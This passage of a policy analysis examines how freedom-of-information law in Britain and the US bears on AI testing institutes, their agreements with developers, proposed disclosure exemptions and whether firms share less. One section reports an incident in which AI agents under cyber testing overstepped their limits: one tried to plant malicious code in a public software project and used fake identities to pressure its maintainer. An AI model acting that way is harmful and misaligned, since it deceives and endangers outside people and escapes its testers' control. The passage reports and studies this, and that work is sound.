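The case also shows that requesters can get some response from White House offices. ONCD and OSTP have handled Protect Democracy's request under the US Act, and ONCD proposed its own regulations for such requests in March 2026. If CAISI officials move to these offices, as Reuters has reported, people should still be able to request the records those officials create there.

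### Other attempts to get the rules and test reports

Hammond has filed his own request for the framework. Neither his request nor Protect Democracy's covers CAISI's test results or the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with the US institute in 2024.

Other requests concern the government's own use of AI. Law Street Media's *FOIA Requesters Probe Trump Administration AI Moves* describes a request from the lawyer Aaron Siri for manuals and policies on Elsa, an AI tool the Food and Drug Administration uses. Such a request is easier to grant because much of the material should be the agency's own instructions to staff. The tool's supplier might still object to releasing technical details.

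Semafor reported in September that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to publish the framework, without using the US Act. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), argues that secrecy would probably reduce public trust in the government.

A group of senators took a more limited approach in August. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Sen. Schiff's office, they asked the administration to explain, within 30 days, its policy on access to models. Unlike Protect Democracy, the senators can't ask a judge to enforce their deadline. They requested an unclassified response, with a classified annex if necessary. The White House could use the same format for the framework by publishing the procedures and keeping the dangerous details in an annex.

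Officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*. Senator Budd's office raised the reported pause in a 26 June letter to the heads of ONCD and OSTP. Compared with this lawsuit, a request for the unpublished reports would better test whether CAISI can keep its own findings secret.

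## What the testing agreements promise and what testers publish

Protect Democracy is suing over rules the US government wrote for every developer. Each developer also agrees separate terms with a tester, and most of those are unpublished too. Britain has published three memorandums with AI companies, none of which has a confidentiality clause. The public has seen only announcements of the American agreements.

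### The texts Britain has published

DSIT signed memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025, OpenAI in July and Google DeepMind in December. The memoranda deal mainly with subjects such as AI in public services, and each contains at most a short paragraph on AISI.

Anthropic agrees in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) to continue its research with AISI on the capabilities and security risks of AI. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) says the partnership "may" grow to include a new programme for sharing technical information. Google DeepMind goes further in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which lasts 36 months, by offering AISI "priority technical access" to its most advanced models.

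None of the three texts commits AISI to keeping a developer's documents confidential or to warning the developer when someone asks for them, both of which a developer worried about information requests would want. The texts also lack a clause explaining how the UK Act applies and a right to approve AISI's reports before publication, which such a developer might also want. The Google DeepMind memorandum has a clause on shared data, but it only requires compliance with privacy law, which wouldn't protect a technical description of a model's safeguards.

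AISI may still have made such promises elsewhere. All three memorandums are voluntary and not legally binding, and they don't affect any binding agreements. In March 2026 an MP asked whether the companies had agreed to measurable deliverables under the memorandums. Narayan replied that the full details of "these agreements" were on the government's website. His answer was about the memorandums, so it doesn't rule out separate contracts.

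Anthropic and OpenAI have given AISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Companies rarely share such material without a nondisclosure agreement, so separate contracts seem likely.

### Agreements without a public text

| Agreement | Date | Public text? |
|---|---|---|
| US institute with Anthropic and with OpenAI | August 2024 | No |
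| DSIT with Anthropic | February 2025 | Yes |
| DSIT with OpenAI | July 2025 | Yes |
| DSIT with Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Yes |
| AISI with Google DeepMind, on research | December 2025 | No |
| CAISI with OpenMined | March 2026 | No |
| AISI with Microsoft | May 2026 | No |
| CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | May 2026 | No |

Google DeepMind's research agreement with AISI is separate from the published memorandum of the same date. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* says the agreement covers joint publications and shared access to data and ideas. Isaac and Larter (2025), in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, specify that Google DeepMind will share "proprietary models, data and ideas". Any confidentiality terms the company negotiated are more likely to be in this unpublished agreement than in the memorandum.

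AISI's *Partnering with Microsoft to strengthen frontier AI safety* announces the deal in a few sentences and refers readers to Microsoft for more. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* covers its deals with both AISI and CAISI. Microsoft promises to share what it learns, but doesn't say whether either one can publish results without Microsoft's approval.

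The American announcements are just as vague about secrecy. In 2024 NIST announced memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Neither announcement mentions confidentiality, warnings about information requests or approval of reports. These omissions are weaker evidence than gaps in the full agreements would be, because press releases leave out most of a contract.

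NIST also said in May that the new agreements built on earlier partnerships, "which have been renegotiated" to reflect the administration's priorities. The quoted phrase more naturally refers to the earlier partnerships, which presumably include those with Anthropic and OpenAI, although Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* applied it to the deals with the three companies in its headline. Anyone requesting the Anthropic and OpenAI agreements should therefore ask for the current versions as well as the 2024 ones.

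### Are CAISI's deals cooperative research agreements?

A cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) would let CAISI protect its own test results for up to five years. CAISI has signed at least one, with the non-profit software developer OpenMined (NIST, *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations*, 2026). NIST doesn't use the term "CRADA" in its announcements about AI developers.

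This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the deals with developers are not CRADAs. The law defines a CRADA by what each side contributes to specified research, whatever the agreement is called. The laboratory can provide staff, facilities or other resources, but not money. Microsoft says that it and NIST will develop shared datasets and testing workflows together, which sounds like the kind of work the law was written for. The case for calling a deal a CRADA is weaker if the developer only provides access to a model and CAISI runs its own test.

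The same law requires each agency to keep a record of its cooperative research agreements, so a requester may be able to find out simply by asking NIST for the entries that involve CAISI. If a developer isn't in that record, CAISI would struggle to claim the five-year protection for that developer's test scores.

### What a promise of secrecy can do

A promise of secrecy can help satisfy one condition of an exemption. In Britain, it helps show that AISI owed a duty of confidence. In the United States, a promise from CAISI would provide the assurance of privacy that some judges may require under Exemption 4.

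A promise of confidentiality can't satisfy the other conditions or override the public's right to request information. In a 1982 case about the financial interests of government consultants, the D.C. Circuit refused to let an agency make documents exempt simply by promising to keep them confidential.

If AISI promised to keep secret "all information relating to the model" in the example file, it would have a stronger case for withholding the safeguards description. The promise would help much less in withholding the table of scores, which AISI produced itself.

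A promise to warn the developer promptly about requests might be more useful, because officials need evidence from the developer to show commercial harm.

A developer's right to approve AISI's reports could weaken the case for withholding the research behind them. Section 22A protects unfinished research only if someone intends to publish a report of it, and that intention looks less firm if the developer can block publication.

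### How access affects what is on file

A developer can most reliably keep a document out of a government's files by not handing it over. But the less a tester receives, the harder it is to test the model thoroughly or check the results later.

With remote access, the model stays on the developer's computers, but the tester keeps the test questions, the model's answers and the scores, and people can request all of these. Testers can probably judge risks most accurately when they can also study a model's internal workings, which remote access usually doesn't allow. They can't repeat a test once the developer has changed or withdrawn the model, but they can recheck the scoring if they kept the answers.

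If a developer shows documents only on its own systems, the tester keeps only its staff's notes. If a later test gave a surprising result, the testers couldn't reread the safeguards description to find out why, and a colleague checking their work would have to rely on their notes.

NIST says its 2026 agreements also support testing in classified environments, and that evaluators from across the government may take part. Classified testing lets evaluators use secret knowledge, for example about weapons. But only people with security clearance can check the work, and outside researchers can't repeat it.

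Testing a model in a classified facility doesn't automatically make the score classified. It may also be unclear which agency has the records. NIST describes CAISI as leading unclassified evaluations, so another agency might lead the classified ones. According to Senator Budd's office, the June executive order gave work to the director of the National Security Agency. The NSA's own secrecy law covers its activities and qualifies under Exemption 3, so test results would be much harder to get from the NSA than from CAISI.

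OpenMined offers a more technical solution. NIST says the agreement with OpenMined is for research into evaluating AI systems when the data, model or test questions have to stay confidential. According to ExecutiveGov, OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets researchers analyse information without seeing it. Typically, the researcher writes an analysis, and the data's owner approves it, runs it on its own computers and sends back only the result.

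CAISI could use this method to measure how often a developer's filter had missed dangerous requests, without receiving customers' conversations. CAISI's files would contain its code and the final figure, so a requester could ask for those but not for the conversations. In principle, the method can also hide a tester's private questions from the developer.

The main disadvantage is that CAISI would learn only what it had thought to ask. Someone reading the conversations might notice an unexpected problem that wouldn't show up in a program's count of missed requests. CAISI would also need a way to confirm that the developer ran the analysis on the right data, and it couldn't go back to the conversations if someone later questioned the figure. In its announcement, NIST describes developing these methods but doesn't say that CAISI has tested any company's model this way.

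### What AISI and the companies publish

When AISI published its first technical results in May 2024, it identified the models by colour, not by name. AISI's *Blog* shows that by the end of that year it had published two evaluations with its American counterpart that named the models, one of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1. The institutes had tested both models before release.

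In December 2025 AISI went back to publishing results without naming the models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of testing and covers models released between 2022 and October 2025. The report plots performance against release date to show the general direction of AI capabilities. Release dates are public, so a knowledgeable reader might guess which models some of the results belong to. If someone requested the names, AISI would need evidence that linking each model to its results would still harm the developer. That evidence would be hard to find for models that newer ones have replaced.

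AISI has named models more often in 2026. In the spring, it published evaluations of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Mythos findings came out six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

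These reports make it harder for AISI to argue that the score of a named model on sale is always too sensitive to release. A requester could ask why another company's scores should be treated differently. AISI would have to give a reason, and it might have a good one, such as a particular weakness that was still unfixed.

In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI also published posts about their work with both institutes, which NIST said described concrete security improvements. The companies can't claim that anything in those posts is still secret, but what they left out may still be confidential. Narayan said in his March answer that the two companies had fixed dozens of vulnerabilities that AISI helped to find before they released their models. Officials could no longer treat the existence of those findings as a secret, but they would have a stronger case for withholding the details, because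 an attack that one company has blocked might still work on another company's model.

Requesters can also learn where to look from a company's post. In June 2024, Anthropic revealed that AISI had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with the American institute (Alder, *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*). Anyone who wanted those results then knew that two governments had received them.

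### What CAISI publishes

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased. It has published reports on only some of these evaluations.

The pause in public reports that officials reportedly ordered in June may not have been complete. AISI's website lists a joint preliminary assessment by the two institutes, released in July, of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Officials may have been mainly concerned about American models, or they may have made an exception for joint work. In November, ABC News was still reporting that the American centre had stopped publishing its research.

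An order not to publish isn't an exemption under freedom of information law, so it has no direct effect on requests. CAISI would still have to find a legal ground for withholding each finished report. A similar order in Britain could help requesters, because AISI could no longer use the section 22A exemption if nobody intended to publish the research.

### The August 2026 incident report

AISI's most revealing publication so far is its *Incident Report* (2026), which describes how some AI agents started to target real people and organisations on the internet during a test. AISI was testing the agents' ability to attack simulated computer networks. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving the test system.

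In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence that any of the agents had caused real-world harm. It had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the conditions differed from ordinary use.

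AISI could have described this without naming anyone, as it had in May 2024. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, reported on 6 August that the models were Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI's own account also gives enough detail to compare them:

| Model | Test runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
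|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in about 21% of its runs, compared with about 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer could easily argue that such a comparison would harm its business, but AISI published the figures within about ten days of discovering the problem. AISI doesn't say whether Anthropic or OpenAI saw the report before publication or had any right to object. It had safety reasons for publishing, so the report doesn't show that it would release routine scores as readily.

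In the report, AISI also says that, as "a trusted testing partner", it can switch off developers' hacking filters. Having published this, AISI could hardly claim that the arrangement is confidential, but the technical instructions for switching off the filters could still be secret.

People could still request plenty of unpublished material. AISI's summary doesn't name the other five models. Their developers might not mind being identified, since none of those models misbehaved, but naming a model could be a problem if its developer hadn't announced it. The full records of the 122 runs would be much harder to get. They may contain personal details of the people the agents contacted, as well as working attack methods that AISI could withhold under the exemptions for national security and crime prevention.

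AISI needed those records to find out what had happened. It searched all the runs with automated tools, had experts read the transcripts, and began checking past evaluations for similar behaviour. If the only transcripts had been on a developer's systems, AISI would have needed the developer's help to investigate the developer's own model. AISI also plans to monitor future tests as they happen, which will probably create more records for people to request.

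## Whether fear of disclosure changes what firms share

AISI plans to monitor its tests more closely, which will leave it with more records, and a developer worried about information requests could respond by sharing less with it. Trade groups have asked the US government to exempt AI companies' reports from disclosure, and bills in Congress would exempt what companies give CAISI. But no AI developer seems to have said publicly that it withheld something from a government tester because of a disclosure law. The best-documented refusal, in September 2026, has a simpler explanation than fear of disclosure.

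### What companies asked for in 2024

The clearest statements on this question come from a dispute over a rule that never took effect. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring developers of the most powerful models to report every quarter on their training plans, how they protected model weights, and the results of tests in which people tried to make the model do dangerous things. The bureau promised in the proposal (Federal Register, 2024) to treat all of this as confidential under section 705 of the Defense Production Act.

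Three trade groups wanted more protection than that, or at least more clarity. CCIA, a lobby group for computer and internet companies, asked the bureau in its *Comments to BIS on Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models* (2024) to state explicitly that the reports would be exempt from requests under the US Act. It argued that this, along with better data security, would build trust between the bureau and companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for the same exemption in a single sentence near the end of its letter. In its *Response to RIN 0694-AJ55* (2024), SIIA, a software industry group, asked only whether the reports would be exempt.

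All three groups wrote less about disclosure law than about the reporting burden. They argued that quarterly reports were too frequent and that the official estimate of about 333 hours of work per company per year was too low. SIIA also wrote more about hackers, whom an exemption from the US Act would not stop, than about people making requests. It pointed to recent breaches of government data and objected to sending sensitive information about AI models by email.

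None of the groups said its members would share less without an exemption. They could hardly have threatened to, because reporting would have been compulsory, although a company can always answer questions narrowly. A trade group also has good reason to ask for an exemption even if its members would have shared everything anyway, since the exemption has no downside for them. The comments are therefore weak evidence of how companies would have behaved.

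According to Bullock (2024), in *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI objected to compulsory reporting. Anthropic wanted reports twice a year, more time to answer questions, some new definitions and secure handling of sensitive information. OpenAI wanted the Bureau of Industry and Security to ask for standardised information relevant to national security and to use it for a narrow purpose. Bullock doesn't mention either company asking for an exemption from the US Freedom of Information Act.

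One commenter, MIRI, is a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI and had no trade secrets at stake. Its *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* supported extensive reporting and suggested several levels of confidentiality. This support for protecting sensitive information is more credible than a company's would be, but it is not an argument for exempting everything.

President Trump revoked the order behind the rule in January 2025, and the bureau doesn't appear to have finalised it. So nobody learned whether an exemption would have led companies to give fuller answers.

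Since then, developers seem to have said little publicly about disclosure law. No developer appears to have asked the UK Parliament for an exemption from the UK Act, even though AISI depends on companies' goodwill. Developers may think the existing exemptions are good enough, or they may raise the subject only in private negotiations with AISI. In the United States, the request now appears mainly in draft laws.

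### Bills that would exempt what companies give CAISI

Four senators from both parties introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) in the U.S. Senate in February. The bill would give CAISI a basis in law and exempt confidential content, "as deemed confidential by the contributing private sector person", from disclosure. It cites FOIA's Exemption 3, as any withholding statute passed since 2009 must.

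To withhold a document under Exemption 4, CAISI has to show, usually with sworn evidence, that the developer actually kept it private and that release would foreseeably harm the developer. The bill would mainly require CAISI to show that the developer had called the document confidential, so the developer's own opinion would settle most disputes. A requester could still argue that text copied from a public website isn't "confidential content", whatever its label, but a judge would have much less to examine.

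The bill would also allow only the company and CAISI to access this content. Taken literally, that would stop CAISI from passing a developer's description of its safeguards to AISI or even to another US agency. The director of NIST could release combined information that doesn't identify companies.

The House Science Committee's June 2026 *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* goes further in one way. It would exempt any information that a company shares with the centre for its work, whether confidential or not, and forbid the centre to publish it without the company's consent. But it would let the centre's director publish any evaluation. The table of scores in the example file could therefore be published while the safeguards description stayed secret. A report that quoted the description would be harder to publish in full.

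The House text also bars federal, state and local governments from using the shared information to regulate the company's related activities. This addresses a different worry, that a regulator will later use what a company tells testers against it. If developers fear regulators more than they fear requesters, exempting their documents from the US Act won't make them much more open.

The House provisions would expire after five years, and they contain no rule about information that companies had already shared. A requester in the sixth year could argue that the exemption no longer applied. The developer would then have to rely on Exemption 4.

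A third proposal, an amendment by Representative Bob Latta that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June, would exempt certain submissions to the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission from disclosure. The exemption would also cover anything derived from a submission that would reveal its substance, and officials would have no discretion to release exempt material. Similar wording in a law on CAISI could protect the parts of the government's own test records that reveal a developer's secrets, such as a log showing how a hidden filter works.

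A much broader House draft includes some of the Senate bill's text, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), but that text may not include the disclosure clause. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that the same draft would extend the 2015 cybersecurity law until 2035. That law has its own disclosure exemption for information that companies share.

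None of these proposals appears to have become law. They show that lawmakers think companies value secrecy, but companies have been giving models to CAISI for testing since 2024 without any such clause.

### What companies have given and refused

Developers were slow to cooperate at first. At the November 2023 summit where Britain launched AISI, leading companies agreed that governments should be able to test models before release. Politico reported the following April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet given AISI pre-release access. People at the companies gave practical reasons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said pre-release testing was very difficult to implement. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, objected to having to satisfy a separate tester in every country.

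Cooperation then grew quickly, at least at Anthropic. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that by September 2025 the company said it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, versions that the public couldn't use, and internal security information. The testers also had data about its classifiers, which are filters that detect dangerous requests. A developer afraid of disclosure would keep this sort of material to itself.

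| Date | What companies gave or withheld |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | Anthropic reveals that AISI tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| September 2025 | Anthropic describes giving testers early models and internal security information |
| April and May 2026 | AISI publishes tests of Claude Mythos Preview, then of a newer version |
| Summer 2026 | AISI tests Mythos 5, which Anthropic otherwise restricts to selected US organisations |
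| Early September 2026 | AISI tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but doesn't get Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 |
| Late September 2026 | The White House reportedly asks both companies to withhold new models until US agencies have tested them |
| October 2026 | The White House reportedly drops the request |

Anthropic kept cooperating after AISI published striking results. In April, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A month later, AISI had a newer version of the model, which completed the attack in six of ten attempts and also solved a second simulation that no model had solved before (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*).

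The UK Act covered AISI throughout this period, so it can't by itself explain why a company cooperated in May and refused in September. The main legal change, the Supreme Court's July 2025 ruling on combining exemptions, made it easier for AISI to withhold information. If companies had been basing their decisions on disclosure law, that ruling should have made them slightly more willing to share.

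### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, which it limited to approved partners, and Fable 5.1, a version with stronger safeguards. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times then reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before release, and that this was the first time a developer had kept a major model from it until after launch. Comparable American organisations did get access, and Anthropic gave no public reason for leaving out AISI.

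British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist. The Cabinet Office was more diplomatic in public. Kelly reported that it told ITPro that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to give AISI their new models until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) treats this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. OpenAI's actions are less clear.

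*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director asked for a US review of AI models before the UK institute tested them, to make sure US systems were secure before anyone shared the models with partners. A senior US official told Politico the request was made "because they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the day after it was reported. The office later refused to release the framework for testing models.

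That explanation doesn't entirely fit what happened earlier in the month, when AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, though US agencies may have tested Astra first. Ticong raises a similar question about Mythos 5, which AISI was allowed to test even though Anthropic had restricted it to American organisations after a US government review.

The White House seems to have changed its mind within weeks. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that American developers could again give AISI early access without upsetting the administration. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the report.

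None of these reports cites disclosure law as a reason for what the companies or the White House did. If Anthropic had mainly feared information requests, sending the model only to American testers would have been an odd choice. The US Act protects a developer's documents well, but it gives CAISI fewer ways than AISI has to withhold its own scores. Anthropic was also giving access to the EU's cybersecurity agency, which is subject to the EU's document-access regulation and began testing the older Mythos 5 in the same week as the Financial Times report.

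### Other reasons to hold back

Government pressure is the best-supported explanation. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic said in its announcement of Mythos 5.1 that it was working with the US government to give more American and international partners access. But the White House request became public more than three weeks after the model's launch, and Anthropic has not confirmed that the request was its reason.

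Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expected more refusals. He argued that the US government increasingly sees the country's lead in AI as a security asset, so a British institute that relies on early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, blamed Britain's regulation of online speech instead. Both theories are about politics between the two countries, so a better exemption in the UK Act would not solve the problem they describe.

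Bad publicity is another plausible explanation. Weeks before the launch, AISI had published its incident report, attributing most of the unauthorised actions to Mythos 5. Anthropic accepted that failures in its model's behaviour and in security controls had contributed to the incident. According to Ticong, it then paused some external hacking tests and tightened its monitoring. The pause might have affected the testing of Mythos 5.1, although Anthropic has not said so.

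Even if the report did discourage Anthropic from sharing information, the UK Act was not the cause, because AISI chose to publish it. A developer that fears this kind of embarrassment would want a right to approve or delay AISI's reports, and exempting its documents from disclosure wouldn't give it that right.

Exemptions from disclosure also don't prevent theft or leaks, because a spy who breaks into a tester's computers or an employee who talks to a reporter doesn't need to file a request. These risks could easily matter more to a developer than lawful disclosure. A thief can take working model weights, while a requester gets only what officials decide to release. A developer worried about theft should care more about a tester's computer security than about its exemptions.

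The staff time that testing takes can also discourage a company from sharing. Employees have to set up access, explain the model and discuss the results, sometimes days before a launch. This explanation fits the companies' complaints in 2024 better than it fits the refusal in 2026, since Anthropic and AISI had run several tests together by then.

A company could also respond to disclosure law in ways outsiders wouldn't notice. It might give AISI the model but describe its safeguards in two vague pages instead of twenty detailed ones. It might explain a weakness by phone, or show a document on a screen without handing it over. News reports reveal whether a tester got a model, but rarely how good the accompanying documents were. Companies' conduct so far is therefore decent evidence that disclosure law doesn't stop them from sharing models, but much weaker evidence on whether it makes their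 documents less detailed.

A fairer test would compare what a developer tells AISI about a model with what it tells a private testing organisation, which neither the UK Act nor the US Act covers directly. If the private tester regularly received fuller documents under similar security, disclosure law would be a more likely explanation for what developers withhold from AISI. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

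### Who requests business information

Research on the US Act does support part of the companies' argument, because businesses make a lot of requests. The law professor Margaret Kwoka examined request logs from six federal agencies in *FOIA, Inc.* (2016). Most of the requests at four of them came from commercial requesters:

| Agency | Share of requests from commercial requesters |
|---|---|
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 69% |
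| Food and Drug Administration | 75% |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 79% |
| Defense Logistics Agency | 96% |

Some of these requesters wanted information about competitors, and others were companies that obtain and sell government records. Kwoka mainly proposed that agencies publish the records businesses request most often, so that staff would have more time for journalists and the public.

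These figures make a request from a rival developer quite plausible. They aren't enough to estimate how often CAISI gets one, because the six agencies aren't a representative sample of the government. At the Department of Homeland Security, for example, many requests come from people seeking immigration files. A rival could also request a trade secret repeatedly and never receive it, although the developer would have to spend time objecting.

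Investors also use the US Act. Antonio Gargano, Alberto Rossi and Russ Wermers filed their own requests to learn who was asking the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for records. In *The Freedom of Information Act and the Race Toward Information Acquisition* (2017), they identified large investors, mainly hedge funds, that regularly requested information that could affect share prices. They examined the trading and found that the requests helped these investors earn abnormal returns, meaning profits beyond what general market movements and ordinary risk would explain.

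The result suggests that records can be valuable even after officials have removed what they consider secret. An unpublished CAISI report that found serious weaknesses in a model from Google or Microsoft could be useful to someone trading that company's shares. Like the FDA, AI testers also produce their own assessments of companies' products, and these assessments are harder to withhold than the companies' documents.

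But investors can profit from a record that reveals no trade secret. An inspection report might show that a factory is badly run, which the public ought to know. Neither study measured whether companies gave the government less information because of freedom of information requests. Drug companies would be a poor test anyway, because their filings are compulsory.

### What aviation and cybersecurity suggest

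Aviation provides the most hopeful example of protected reporting. The US aviation regulator started a scheme in 1975 for pilots and others to report safety problems. Pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the body that could punish them, so the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports the next year. NASA removes details that could identify people and puts many of the reports in a public database. The scheme received about 400 reports a month in its early days and more than 8,000 a month in recent years.

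Confidentiality probably helped, but these numbers can't show how much. Pilots who promptly report an accidental violation can usually avoid a penalty, which gives them another reason to take part. Air traffic grew over the same period, and nobody ran a similar scheme without confidentiality for comparison. Pilots are also protecting their careers, while an AI company is protecting a product and its market share.

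AI testers can learn more from the scheme's design than from its numbers. NASA keeps the reporter's identity secret but publishes much of the report. A similar scheme for AI could publish descriptions of new attacks on models without naming the developer that found them. It would work less well for a test of one well-known model, because readers might recognise the model from its abilities or release date.

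Congress added a more direct protection for aviation companies in 1996. The regulator can't disclose volunteered safety information if it finds that disclosure would discourage people from providing such information, that receiving the information helps it improve safety, and that withholding it is consistent with its safety duties. Under the Senate's CAISI bill, the company rather than officials would decide what counted as confidential.

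Experience in cybersecurity gives less support for an exemption. In the early 2000s, companies told Congress they were reluctant to share information about weaknesses in power grids, pipelines and other critical infrastructure, partly because people could request it. Congress exempted this information from disclosure in 2002. In 2006, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the programme using the exemption had received only about 260 submissions. Companies still worried about how the government would use their information and who else would see it.

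The 2015 cybersecurity law combined an exemption from disclosure with protection from some lawsuits. Even so, few organisations outside the federal government sent information through the government's automated system in its first years. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of threat indicators shared through the system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, although the exemption was still in force. One major cause was that a federal agency stopped sharing because of security concerns.

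An exemption could work better for AI developers than it did for those companies. Only a handful of developers deal with AISI and CAISI, they do so directly, and they benefit when testers find weaknesses before a launch. Thousands of companies could have joined the cybersecurity scheme, many with little to gain. But the 2002 and 2015 laws still suggest that an exemption achieves little if companies distrust the recipient or see no benefit in sharing.

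The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lapsed in October 2025, and Congress later revived it. Researchers could compare how much companies shared before, during and after the lapse, but they would struggle to isolate the effect of the law's protection from disclosure, because its protection from lawsuits lapsed at the same time.

### The case against more secrecy

Critics argue that exemptions protect companies from embarrassment as well as from competitors. Christopher Morten, a law professor, argues in *Publicizing Corporate Secrets* (2023) that US regulators should do more to share company secrets selectively with people who can use them for the public good, such as researchers. Recipients could agree to conditions that keep the secrets from competitors. Such conditions can't be attached to information released under the UK and US disclosure laws, so a tester would need the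 developer's consent or some other legal authority. The Senate's CAISI bill would make this kind of sharing harder because it would allow only the company and CAISI to see the material.

A case from medicine shows what outsiders can find. For years, researchers from Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, pressed the EU's medicines regulator and the manufacturer Roche for full reports of trials of the flu drug Tamiflu. Their 2014 review found that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by about 17 hours. It found no reliable evidence that the drug kept people out of hospital, although governments had spent heavily on stockpiles. Roche disputed the conclusions, but without the reports, nobody outside the company and its regulators could have had a properly informed argument about the drug.

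Documents about AI safeguards could be just as revealing as those about drug trials if a developer's public claims were better than its private results. The public needs them less when an AI model is on sale, because researchers can test the model themselves, whereas they can't easily repeat a large drug trial. They can't do the same for a model that only approved partners may use. Secrecy about a model like Mythos 5.1 therefore harms the public more than secrecy about an ordinary chatbot.

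Another objection is that secrecy helps the biggest companies. The coalition that asked the White House to publish its testing framework made this argument. Its members include the conservative group Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen. Officials had shown the framework to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers, according to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*. Large developers that know how the government will review their models can prepare for it, which gives them an advantage over smaller developers that have to guess.

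The best reply is that hostile states could use a published list of checks to work out what testers miss. This argument is stronger for the private test questions in the example file than for the standard terms of the access agreement.

Developers can also reply that disclosure is useless if it leads firms to withhold their models, because AISI would then have no findings to publish. That is a serious argument as long as testing is voluntary. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, drew a different conclusion from the Mythos 5.1 episode. He said an institute that depends on volunteers "has no teeth" and called for compulsory independent testing, which would make the threat to withdraw much weaker.

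Developers need to trust AISI to protect their methods, and the public needs to trust it to report a dangerous model even if the developer objects. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the decision on Mythos 5.1 a "worrying precedent", partly because he thinks AISI has more capacity than CAISI. If AISI promised developers more secrecy to avoid another refusal, it would also need to publish enough of its findings for people to judge whether it was still independent.
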